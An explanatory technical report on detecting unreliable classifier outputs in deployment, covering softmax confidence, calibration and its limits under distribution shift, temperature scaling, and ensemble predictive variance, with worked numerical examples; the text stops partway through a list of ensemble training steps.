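# Detecting unreliable classifier outputs in deployment: predictive variance and the maximum predicted probability

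## What a classifier's confidence is and what a monitor does with it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a card payment as "genuine" or "fraudulent", or an eye scan as "healthy" or "diseased". Developers train it on examples whose correct class, the label, is known, and measure its accuracy on labelled examples they have held back. They then use it on unlabelled inputs, where its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. Monitoring, which means continuing to measure the system in use, is patchy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

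Most classifiers output a probability with each answer. A common kind of monitor relies on these probabilities, and someone investigates when they drop. How sensible this is depends on where the probabilities come from.

### From raw scores to a predictive distribution

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the total:

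pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and n is the number of classes.

Suppose a classifier sorts customers' emails into billing, delivery and faults, and one email gets scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. These three probabilities are the predictive distribution. The classifier's answer is "billing", the class with the highest probability. That probability, 0.844, is the maximum predicted probability, which people usually read as the classifier's confidence.

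Monitors also use two other summaries of the same list. The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest entries, here 0.730. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all classes, here 0.52. With three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally probable. The maximum, margin and entropy mostly move together, but they can disagree. For example, the distributions (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have the same maximum, but the first is more uncertain by margin (0.21 against 0.40), while the second is more uncertain by entropy (0.95 against 0.72). The summaries can't disagree when there are only two classes, because one probability then determines the other. None of them includes the predictive variance, which is how much a class's probability differs across several models that all fit the training data, so measuring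 it requires more than one model.

Two properties of softmax matter later on. First, exponentials grow fast, so a modest change in a score can change the probabilities a lot. Raising the billing score from 3 to 4, for example, lifts its probability from 0.844 to 0.936. Second, the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −7, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same distribution as 3, 1 and 0, even if they come from an email that resembles none of the three kinds.

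### Labels that come late or never

An operator who gets the true labels quickly could count the classifier's errors, but in card fraud the labels often take days. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the blocking of that card in a working system. Investigators blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Some frauds were discovered only when cardholders reported them weeks later.

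In lending, some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so the classifier's own decisions determine which of its predictions can be checked. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a further problem in medicine, where a system's recommendation may change the patient's outcome, which later serves as the label.

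Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the effect of this delay on an alarm that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% below its starting level. The alarm went off shortly after the damage began when labels were instant, but it never went off before the simulation ended when labels were delayed by months to years, as is usual for mental-health outcomes.

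Operators can partly work around the shortage of labels by paying to label a small sample of each batch, an approach that *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) formalises. Hospitals can also extract substitute labels from radiologists' written reports, although these labels contain mistakes. The shortage is still common enough that *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. The classifier's own probabilities, by contrast, are available immediately at no extra cost.

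### Flagging one answer, flagging a whole system

A monitor can use those probabilities in two ways. It can flag single answers, for example by sending an email to a person when its maximum predicted probability is under 0.70. A tutorial on uncertainty estimates by CREATIS-MYRIAD, a medical-imaging group, lists handing cases over to human experts among the main uses of such estimates. The monitor can also check a batch, such as all of yesterday's emails, for signs that the whole system has got worse.

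Checking individual outputs and monitoring the whole system involve different evidence and different responses. One email with a confidence of 0.40 is weak evidence of a problem with the system, since every stream contains a few hard cases. A fall in the daily average confidence from 0.92 to 0.88 may be strong evidence even if no single email looks odd. Reading one email takes a minute, while retraining a classifier may take weeks. For batches, Dolin and colleagues call for two separate statistical tests, one for a change in the data and one for a loss of performance larger than a tolerance fixed in advance, because data can change without harming performance.

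Thresholding the maximum predicted probability in its present form dates to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which tested whether low values identify wrong answers and inputs from outside the training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the method a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

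A threshold determines a monitor's detection rate, the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags. Suppose the email classifier gives three wrong answers, with confidences 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, and four right ones, with confidences 0.65, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. A monitor that flags everything below 0.80 catches two of the three wrong answers, a detection rate of 67%, and flags one of the four right answers, a false alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers one. For a batch monitor, the detection rate is the share of changed batches it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unchanged batches it flags.

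The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower maximum predicted probability than a randomly chosen right one. The seven emails form twelve such pairs, and the wrong answer has the lower probability in nine of them, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

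On three standard image collections Hendrycks and Gimpel found the following:

| Images | Share of answers wrong | AUROC for finding wrong answers | Average maximum probability on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

The maximum predicted probability works well here for ranking answers from least to most reliable. A measure closely related to entropy gave much the same results.

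The high AUROC figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because errors are rare. The digit classifier gets 169 of 10,000 digits wrong. A threshold with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 152 of these errors along with about 490 correct answers, so roughly three in four flags would be mistaken. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare errors are. For the digit classifier, this area is 48%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

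They have weak grounds for reading the last column of the table as proof that the probabilities mislead. A classifier that gave every answer at 98% confidence and was right 98% of the time would average 98% on its wrong answers, yet its confidence would still match its accuracy. Their results on inputs unlike the training data are more worrying. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 93% confidence on text from blogs, and the AUROC for telling blog words from newspaper words was only 61%.

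### What can change after release

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to validate a classifier and the data it receives in deployment. Three pure forms of this shift have names.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them, which still have the labels "cat" and "dog".

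In label shift the classes become more or less frequent while each looks the same as before, as when flu cases multiply in winter.

In concept shift, the correct label for an input changes. For example, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on the region.

Covariate shift can set off a confidence alarm, but only if the unfamiliar inputs also lower the top probability. Label shift can set it off just by changing the mix of classes. For example, a classifier's top probability might average 0.95 on emails about billing and 0.75 on emails about faults. If the mix changes from 90% billing and 10% faults to 60% and 40%, the overall average falls from 0.93 to 0.87, even though the classifier handles each kind as well as before. Prati and de Faria make the same point about accuracy, which also changes with the mix of classes and can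 trigger needless alarms.

A monitor that sees only the classifier's confidence can't detect pure concept shift, where the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs doesn't. The classifier computes its probabilities only from the input, so their distribution stays the same too, and tuning the alarm threshold doesn't help. In the textbook's extreme case, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight and every "dog" a "cat". A classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, with the same confidence. Solozobov found a corresponding result after adding artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free indicators caught covariate drift in every monitoring window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

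A classifier may also receive inputs from classes it doesn't have. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose vision software learned from street scenes without a class for dogs, so every label it can give the dog is wrong. They also warn against equating unfamiliar inputs with dangerous ones, since classifiers get some strange inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong. They would judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches.

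### Two reasons to distrust the raw scores

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a 2024 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner give two reasons why softmax scores are generally poor indicators of uncertainty. Training rewards accurate answers rather than calibrated probabilities, and the scores must sum to one even when no class fits.

Rudner and Toner give the example of a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a bug splattered across the page. It must still divide 100% among the ten digits. It could in theory give each digit 10%, but softmax outputs are rarely that even. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, the maximum predicted probability averaged 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher still, so a monitor could have partly separated the two by comparing each score with the usual level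 for digits (the AUROC was 90%). Adding an eleventh class for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, Rudner and Toner explain, because the classifier would have to learn that class from examples, and developers have no data that represents everything a page might contain other than a digit.

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p for every p, so 80 out of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To check calibration, they group answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. On CIFAR-100, the confidence of a small network of an older design was fairly close to its accuracy. A modern network with 110 layers was more accurate, but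 its confidence was well above its accuracy.

The usual training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. With unlimited data, the classifier that states the true probabilities has the lowest average penalty. Rudner and Toner concede in an endnote that this discourages confident mistakes to some extent. But once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower the penalty further just by raising its confidence. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 on a correct answer, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, where late in training the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images got worse.

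So the first reason holds for the level of the confidence scores but is weaker for their order. Rudner and Toner see no particular reason to believe that an answer at 99.9% is reliably more likely to be right than one at 95%, but AUROCs of 87% to 97% show that higher scores do tend to go with right answers on familiar inputs. The level is also easier to correct. Temperature scaling, the method Guo and colleagues favour, divides all raw scores by one number fitted on held-out labelled data. Dividing the email's raw scores by 2 lowers its confidence from 0.844 to 0.629 without changing the answer.

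The definition above covers only the largest entry and is called top-label calibration. Full calibration requires the whole list to match the true shares. Among all emails given 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, 60% must be about billing, 30% about delivery and 10% about faults. If the true shares were 60%, 10% and 30%, the top entry would be right but the other two would be wrong. Both kinds of calibration hold for a particular population of inputs, and Rudner and Toner stress that neither is guaranteed to hold on data meaningfully different from the training data.

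## When the average maximum probability equals accuracy

If a classifier's confidence is calibrated on a set of inputs, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy. An operator could then calculate accuracy from the outputs without waiting for labels, and an 8-point fall in average confidence would mean an 8-point fall in accuracy. But the classifier must be calibrated on the inputs now arriving, and developers can usually check calibration only on past inputs that have been labelled.

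### The identity and its proof

Let S be the maximum predicted probability for an input, and let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Top-label calibration means that P(C = 1 | S = s) = s at every confidence level s. Accuracy is the overall probability that C = 1, so

accuracy = P(C = 1) = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = E[S].

The middle step averages over the confidence levels, which is always valid. The last step replaces P(C = 1 | S) with S, which is valid only if the classifier is calibrated. E[S] is the mean maximum predicted probability, which completes the proof. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues prove the same result using Bayes' rule in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025). They point out that researchers had often used average confidence as a simple baseline for estimating accuracy without properly exploring its theory.

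Suppose the email classifier classifies 1,000 emails in a week, 800 with confidence 0.95 and 200 with confidence 0.55. Its mean confidence is 0.87. If it is calibrated, it gets about 760 of the first group and 110 of the second right, for an expected accuracy of 0.87. The next week brings more hard emails, and the split becomes 600 and 400. Mean confidence falls to 0.79. If the classifier is still calibrated, it gets about 570 + 220 = 790 emails right, so its expected accuracy also falls to 0.79.

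A classifier's average confidence can match its accuracy by luck, when overconfidence at some confidence levels cancels underconfidence at others. A match on a test set therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is calibrated.

Chance also matters in small batches. Kivimäki and colleagues show that the variance of the mean confidence of n independent inputs is at most 1/(4n), so the standard deviation is at most 5 points for a batch of 100 and 1 point for a batch of 2,500. The number of correct answers also varies, even once the confidences are known. If the answers are right or wrong independently, its variance is the sum of s(1 − s) over the batch. For the 1,000 emails of the second week, the standard deviation is about 11, so the number of correct answers would fall between about 768 and 812 in 95% of such weeks. In a batch of 100 emails with the same mix, accuracy could easily be from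 72% to 86%. The range is wider still if errors come in clusters, for example because many customers forward the same confusing letter.

Kivimäki and colleagues checked these results on simulated data that were calibrated by construction. They drew a confidence score for each prediction and marked the prediction correct with that probability. By drawing fewer high scores, they lowered the accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%, and the mean confidence followed it without systematic error. Their 95% intervals contained the true batch accuracy roughly 95% of the time, for batches of 100 to 500 predictions. This confirms the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that real classifiers stay calibrated when their inputs change.

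### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose the classifier gives confidence 0.80 to every email, and is right on 90% of emails typed on computers and 70% of emails typed on phones. If the validation data contain equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80%, and it is perfectly calibrated.

Now customers move to their phones, and the mix becomes 10% A and 90% B. Accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.72. The mean confidence is still 0.80, so the alarm doesn't go off. A more sensitive threshold wouldn't help, because the confidence scores haven't changed. This is a pure covariate shift, and the classifier is still as accurate on each kind of email as before.

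To see what went wrong, let r(x) be the true probability that the answer to input x is correct, and s(x) the confidence the classifier gives it. Then

accuracy − mean confidence = E[r(x) − s(x)],

where the average runs over the inputs now arriving. The difference r(x) − s(x) is +0.10 in group A and −0.10 in group B. These errors cancel when the groups are equally common, and leave a gap of −0.08 when nine in ten emails come from phones. Calibration on old data guarantees only that the errors cancel in the old mix. If the developers had calibrated the groups separately, the confidence would have been 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, and its average would have fallen to 0.72 along with the accuracy. But to do that they would have had to know which groups to separate.

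*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) measures this problem with "grouping loss", which is how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same score. For squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of those probabilities, here 0.01. The paper gives the example of a calibrated cancer classifier that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a set of patients, when everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup does.

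They also looked for grouping loss in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They sorted the answers by confidence, split each confidence level into two regions using the network's internal features, and compared the accuracy of the regions. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. Even after recalibration had made one network's confidence match its accuracy overall, it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss, though the method gives only a lower bound and may have missed some. This contrast is a problem for monitoring, because developers who search their validation data for groups like A and B may find none and then encounter them once the inputs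 change.

Sometimes the groups are easy to identify because they are the classes the classifier predicts. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) examined a network on CIFAR-10. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 was close to the accuracy. But accuracy was only about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Few answers were in this range, since about 92% of all answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more, where the gaps were much smaller.

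Demographic groups can show the same pattern. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports a classifier's confidence and accuracy on survey data for twelve groups defined by ethnicity and education. Mean confidence ranged only from 0.559 to 0.582 across the groups, while accuracy ranged from 0.443 to 0.548. If the population shifted entirely from Asian and other respondents with some college education to Hispanic respondents with a college degree, accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points and mean confidence by only 0.2 percentage points. The classifier was somewhat overconfident in every group, but correcting its overall confidence level would not remove the differences between groups.

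### Three levels of calibration

So far only top-label calibration has mattered. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also define class-wise and full calibration. Class-wise calibration considers each class separately and requires P(Y = k | pₖ = s) = s for every class k, where Y is the true class. For example, of all emails given 0.30 for delivery, counted together regardless of their other two probabilities, 30% are about delivery. Full calibration conditions on the entire list of probabilities and requires P(Y = k | p = (s₁, …, sₙ)) = sₖ for every class k.

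Gupta and Ramdas use "confidence calibration" for what this report calls top-label calibration. They use "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, which requires that, within each predicted class, answers given 80% probability be right 80% of the time. This condition would have exposed the problem they found on CIFAR-10, but it wouldn't expose the problem with groups A and B if the classifier gave the same answer to both.

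Full calibration implies top-label and class-wise calibration, but neither of them implies full calibration. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a three-class example that has no top-label or class-wise error but is not fully calibrated. Among inputs with the output (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), class 1 never occurs. Among inputs with the output (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), it occurs 20% of the time. If the two outputs are equally common, class 1 occurs in 10% of these inputs overall, so its predicted probability of 10% is correct on average but wrong for each output.

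The class-wise error can be smaller than the top-label error, although *Metrics reloaded* ranks it as at least as large. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that a classifier can in rare cases be class-wise calibrated without being top-label calibrated. This can happen when a probability such as 0.4 is the largest in some predictions but not in others. It might be too high where it is the largest and too low elsewhere, and the two errors would cancel out in the class-wise average.

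Developers mostly check top-label calibration because checking full calibration takes far too much data. Suppose a classifier gives its probabilities in tenths. There are 66 possible lists of probabilities with three classes, 1,001 with five, and 92,378 with ten, and checking full calibration requires enough labelled examples for each list to measure how often each class occurs. Checking top-label calibration requires at most ten groups of examples. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a fully calibrated classifier from a badly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes.

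### Why the smaller probabilities matter

The identity uses only the largest predicted probability for each input, so a monitor that only tracks average confidence can ignore the smaller ones. The smaller probabilities matter when correcting the classifier for a change or acting on its output.

Suppose the developers trained the email classifier on equal numbers of billing, delivery and fault emails. Then a postal strike changes the frequencies to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, while each kind of email looks the same as before. This is label shift, and for a known change in frequencies it has an exact correction. If wₖ is the old frequency of class k and wₖ′ the new one, the corrected probability is

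pₖ′ = pₖ(wₖ′/wₖ) / [p₁(w₁′/w₁) + … + pₙ(wₙ′/wₙ)].

This works because a delivery email is as likely to get any particular output as before, but there are now 1.8 times as many of them, so 1.8 times as many delivery emails get that output. The counts for the other two kinds shrink to 0.6 times their old values. Dividing by the total turns the new counts back into probabilities. Since the old frequencies were equal here, they cancel, and we only need to multiply by the new frequencies before dividing.

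Take two emails, P and Q, with the same maximum predicted probability:

| Email | Original output (billing, delivery, faults) | Multiplied by (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Divided by the total | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.10, 0.18, 0.04) | (0.31, 0.56, 0.13) | delivery |
| Q | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.10, 0.06, 0.08) | (0.42, 0.25, 0.33) | billing |

Without the correction, the classifier would label both emails "billing" with confidence 0.5, although the true chance of "billing" is now 0.31 for P and 0.42 for Q. A monitor that stores only the maximum probability can't distinguish the two emails, so it can't correct either confidence.

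The counting argument works if the original lists were fully calibrated, but top-label calibration isn't enough. Suppose the true shares among emails with P's output were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 before the strike. P's top probability matched the true share, so a top-label check would have found no error. The correction would still change the answer to "delivery" and give it a probability of 0.56, although its true probability is 0.25.

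Full calibration also matters because some errors do more harm than others. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a lack of it could matter in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences. Suppose a classifier sorts skin lesions into harmless, infected and cancerous, and we assign a loss of 10 to a biopsy, whatever it finds, and 100 to sending a cancer patient home. Leaving infections aside, a biopsy is worth doing whenever the probability of cancer is above 0.10. For an output of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the expected loss from sending the patient home is 5, so the doctor should do so. For (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) it is 25, so the doctor should order the biopsy. Both outputs predict "harmless" with confidence 0.70, but the decision depends on the probability of cancer, which top-label calibration does not check.

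### Expected calibration error and its weaknesses

The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error or ECE, averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over M confidence bins, weighting each bin by its share of the n answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose 800 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 are right 92% of the time, and 200 answers with an average confidence of 0.55 are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 points. Mean confidence is 87% and accuracy is 85.6%, a gap of 1.4 points, because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE measured on the same data. So if the ECE were 2 points both before and after a change, an 8-point fall in average confidence would mean that accuracy had fallen by between 4 and 12 points. But an operator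 without labels can't measure the ECE after the change, and the old value sets no limit on the new one, as with groups A and B, where the ECE goes from 0 to 8 points.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence scores are useful. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every input, even though these scores provide no information about which answers are wrong. The model's ECE would be about zero, but its AUROC for finding errors would be 50%, the same as guessing. *CALIBER* therefore reports the AUROC next to the ECE.

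The result also depends on the width of the bins. A wide bin can hide errors that cancel. If answers at 0.81 are right 89% of the time and equally many answers at 0.89 are right 81% of the time, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.85. Narrow bins inflate the measured error because each contains few answers, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy can't cancel when their absolute values are averaged. Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the gap in a bin of 25 answers with confidence 0.80 averages about 6 points.

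Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a squared version of ECE, so that developers can see whether an apparent error could be due to chance. Anyone comparing two published ECE figures should at least check that both use the same kind of bins and a similar amount of data.

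### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling puts its one fitted number, the temperature T, into the softmax formula:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)].

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T increases, the maximum predicted probability falls towards 1/n, and as T approaches zero, it rises towards 1. An operator who can see only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing each result by their sum. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty, −ln p, on the held-out data.

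When Guo and colleagues introduced the method to deep learning in 2017, they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace it to a test for two-class predictions that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that lets the scores of different classes affect each other, raised the ECE to 25.49%. With a hundred classes, matrix scaling has thousands of parameters, so it overfits the validation data.

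Overconfidence of this kind is still common. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that the ECE of image classifiers and fine-tuned language models was lowest early in training and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. An untreated standard network had an ECE of 3.36% on CIFAR-10 and 9.19% on CIFAR-100.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the scores that never changes the predicted class. It therefore cannot lower a classifier's accuracy, but it also cannot correct a wrong prediction, only change its confidence.

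The correction also can't separate groups A and B, because two inputs with the same predictive distribution before it have the same one after it. Using one temperature for all classes can even worsen calibration for some of them. According to Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Lowering every confidence makes the overall average match accuracy but increases the underconfidence about rare classes. The researchers instead fit a separate temperature for each class.

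*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves a more basic limit for classes that partly overlap, where some inputs could belong to either of two classes with probability 0.5 each. On these inputs, a network that has fitted its training data perfectly tends to assign a very high probability to one of the two classes and to spread the rest about equally over all the others. With ten classes, a temperature that lowered the top probability to the correct 0.5 would spread the other 0.5 over nine classes, giving the true alternative about 0.06. The same temperature would also lower confidence outside the overlap, where high confidence is correct. Even the best possible temperature, chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities, does no better than random guessing in the limit of many classes. The proof assumes that the network's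 scores barely change close to its training examples, an assumption Chidambaram and Ge support with experiments.

Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting the temperature can also fail if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration data. The penalty then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen if the calibration set is small and the classifier is good. A simple safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) instead sets the temperature so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the validation data. This suits a confidence monitor well because it makes the identity hold at the start.

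None of these choices ensures that the average maximum probability will equal accuracy on later data. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, and Xie and colleagues say that corrections applied after training perform poorly under distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted. Kivimäki and colleagues object that this evidence concerns softmax classifiers with temperature scaling, and that other methods may hold up better. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues propose one such method for two-class problems in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025).

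### When confidence and accuracy part ways

An operator without labels can measure whether average confidence fell, but not whether accuracy did. No method can determine that from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data changed. A few labels from the new data help a great deal. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample to train a second model that predicts where the old classifier is likely to be wrong. Such a model could learn that the classifier is less reliable on emails sent from phones, even though its confidence is the same as on other emails.

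Each of the four possible combinations has at least one ordinary cause:

| | Accuracy fell | Accuracy did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence fell | More hard inputs arrive, and the classifier is calibrated on them. In the email example, both numbers fall from 87% to 79%. | A software update raises the temperature from 1 to 2. The billing email's confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629, but every answer stays the same. |
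| Average confidence did not fall | The mix moves from group A to group B. Accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, while confidence stays at 0.80. Concept shift can do the same. | Nothing relevant has changed, or the new inputs are ones the classifier handles equally well and with equal confidence. |

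## What variance across models adds, and what it cannot show

Training the same classifier twice on the same examples, with different random starting weights, produces two slightly different models. Their predictions are usually similar on inputs that resemble the training examples but can differ a lot on others. Predictive variance measures how much the predictions differ.

### Splitting the variance of a yes-or-no answer

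Let Y be 1 if a card payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine. Several models, the members of an ensemble, each give a probability p that Y = 1, and the ensemble's own output is their average, p̄. If we pick a member at random and draw Y with that member's probability, Y has mean p̄ and therefore variance p̄(1 − p̄). This total has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where E and Var run over the members. To check this, write the first part as p̄ − E[p²] and the second as E[p²] − p̄². The two E[p²] terms cancel and leave p̄ − p̄². Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the split from the law of total variance and apply it to each class separately.

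The first part, the average of p(1 − p), is the variance that would remain if we knew which member's probability was correct. Researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the predictive variance, estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2024), give a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove, given the same input features and the same way of labelling, and aleatoric uncertainty is everything else.

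Take two payments for which the ensemble's average is 0.5:

| Members' probabilities of fraud | Average | Average of p(1 − p) | Predictive variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0.05, half at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

The maximum predicted probability is 0.50 for both payments, so a confidence monitor treats them alike. If the members are right about the first payment, half of all such payments are fraudulent, and more training examples of the same kind won't help, so an investigator needs different information, for instance from a call to the cardholder. For the second payment, at least half of the members are badly wrong, and labelling some similar payments and retraining would probably show which ones.

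An operator who ran only one member on the second payment would have seen a confidence of 0.95. Averaging the members' predictions lowers the maximum predicted probability to 0.50, so it already reflects their disagreement. The operator can then tell from the predictive variance that it is low because the members disagree.

Entropy can be split in the same way. The entropy of the average output equals the average entropy of the members plus the mutual information between the class and the choice of member. The mutual information is how much uncertainty about the class would fall, on average, if we learned which member to use. The split is 0.69 = 0.69 + 0 for the first payment and 0.69 = 0.20 + 0.49 for the second.

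Entropy handles any number of classes at once, whereas Sale and colleagues add up the variances of the separate classes. The two measures can also rank inputs differently. Two members that predict 0.45 and 0.55 have a predictive variance of 0.0025, as do two that predict 0.05 and 0.15, but the mutual information is 0.005 for the first pair and 0.014 for the second. Sale and colleagues prefer variance because they think a measure of disagreement should depend only on how far apart the members are. One could object that a fraud department has good reason to care that 15% is three times 5%.

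Calculating variance separately for each class could help show which classes need more labeled examples. Sale and colleagues show a body scan for which their ensemble had almost no predictive variance for melanoma but a lot for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital that wanted to improve the classifier could ask its experts to label more examples of those two diseases instead of every disease.

With a single model, the predictive variance is always zero, which leaves only p(1 − p). For two classes, this adds nothing to the maximum predicted probability s. Since s is either p or 1 − p, p(1 − p) equals s(1 − s), which falls steadily from 0.25 at s = 0.5 to 0 at s = 1. Flagging every answer with p(1 − p) above 0.16 is therefore the same as flagging every answer with s below 0.80. A dashboard that shows "confidence" and "variance" for one binary model shows the same information twice. With three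 or more classes, the sum of p(1 − p) also depends on the smaller probabilities, as entropy does, but it still describes only one model's distribution.

### Three ways to obtain the spread

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the most direct method:

1. Choose a training penalty that favours true probabilities, such as −ln p.
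2. Give each of M copies of the network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set, in its own random order.
4. Run every new input through all M copies, average their probabilities, and compute the variance for each class.

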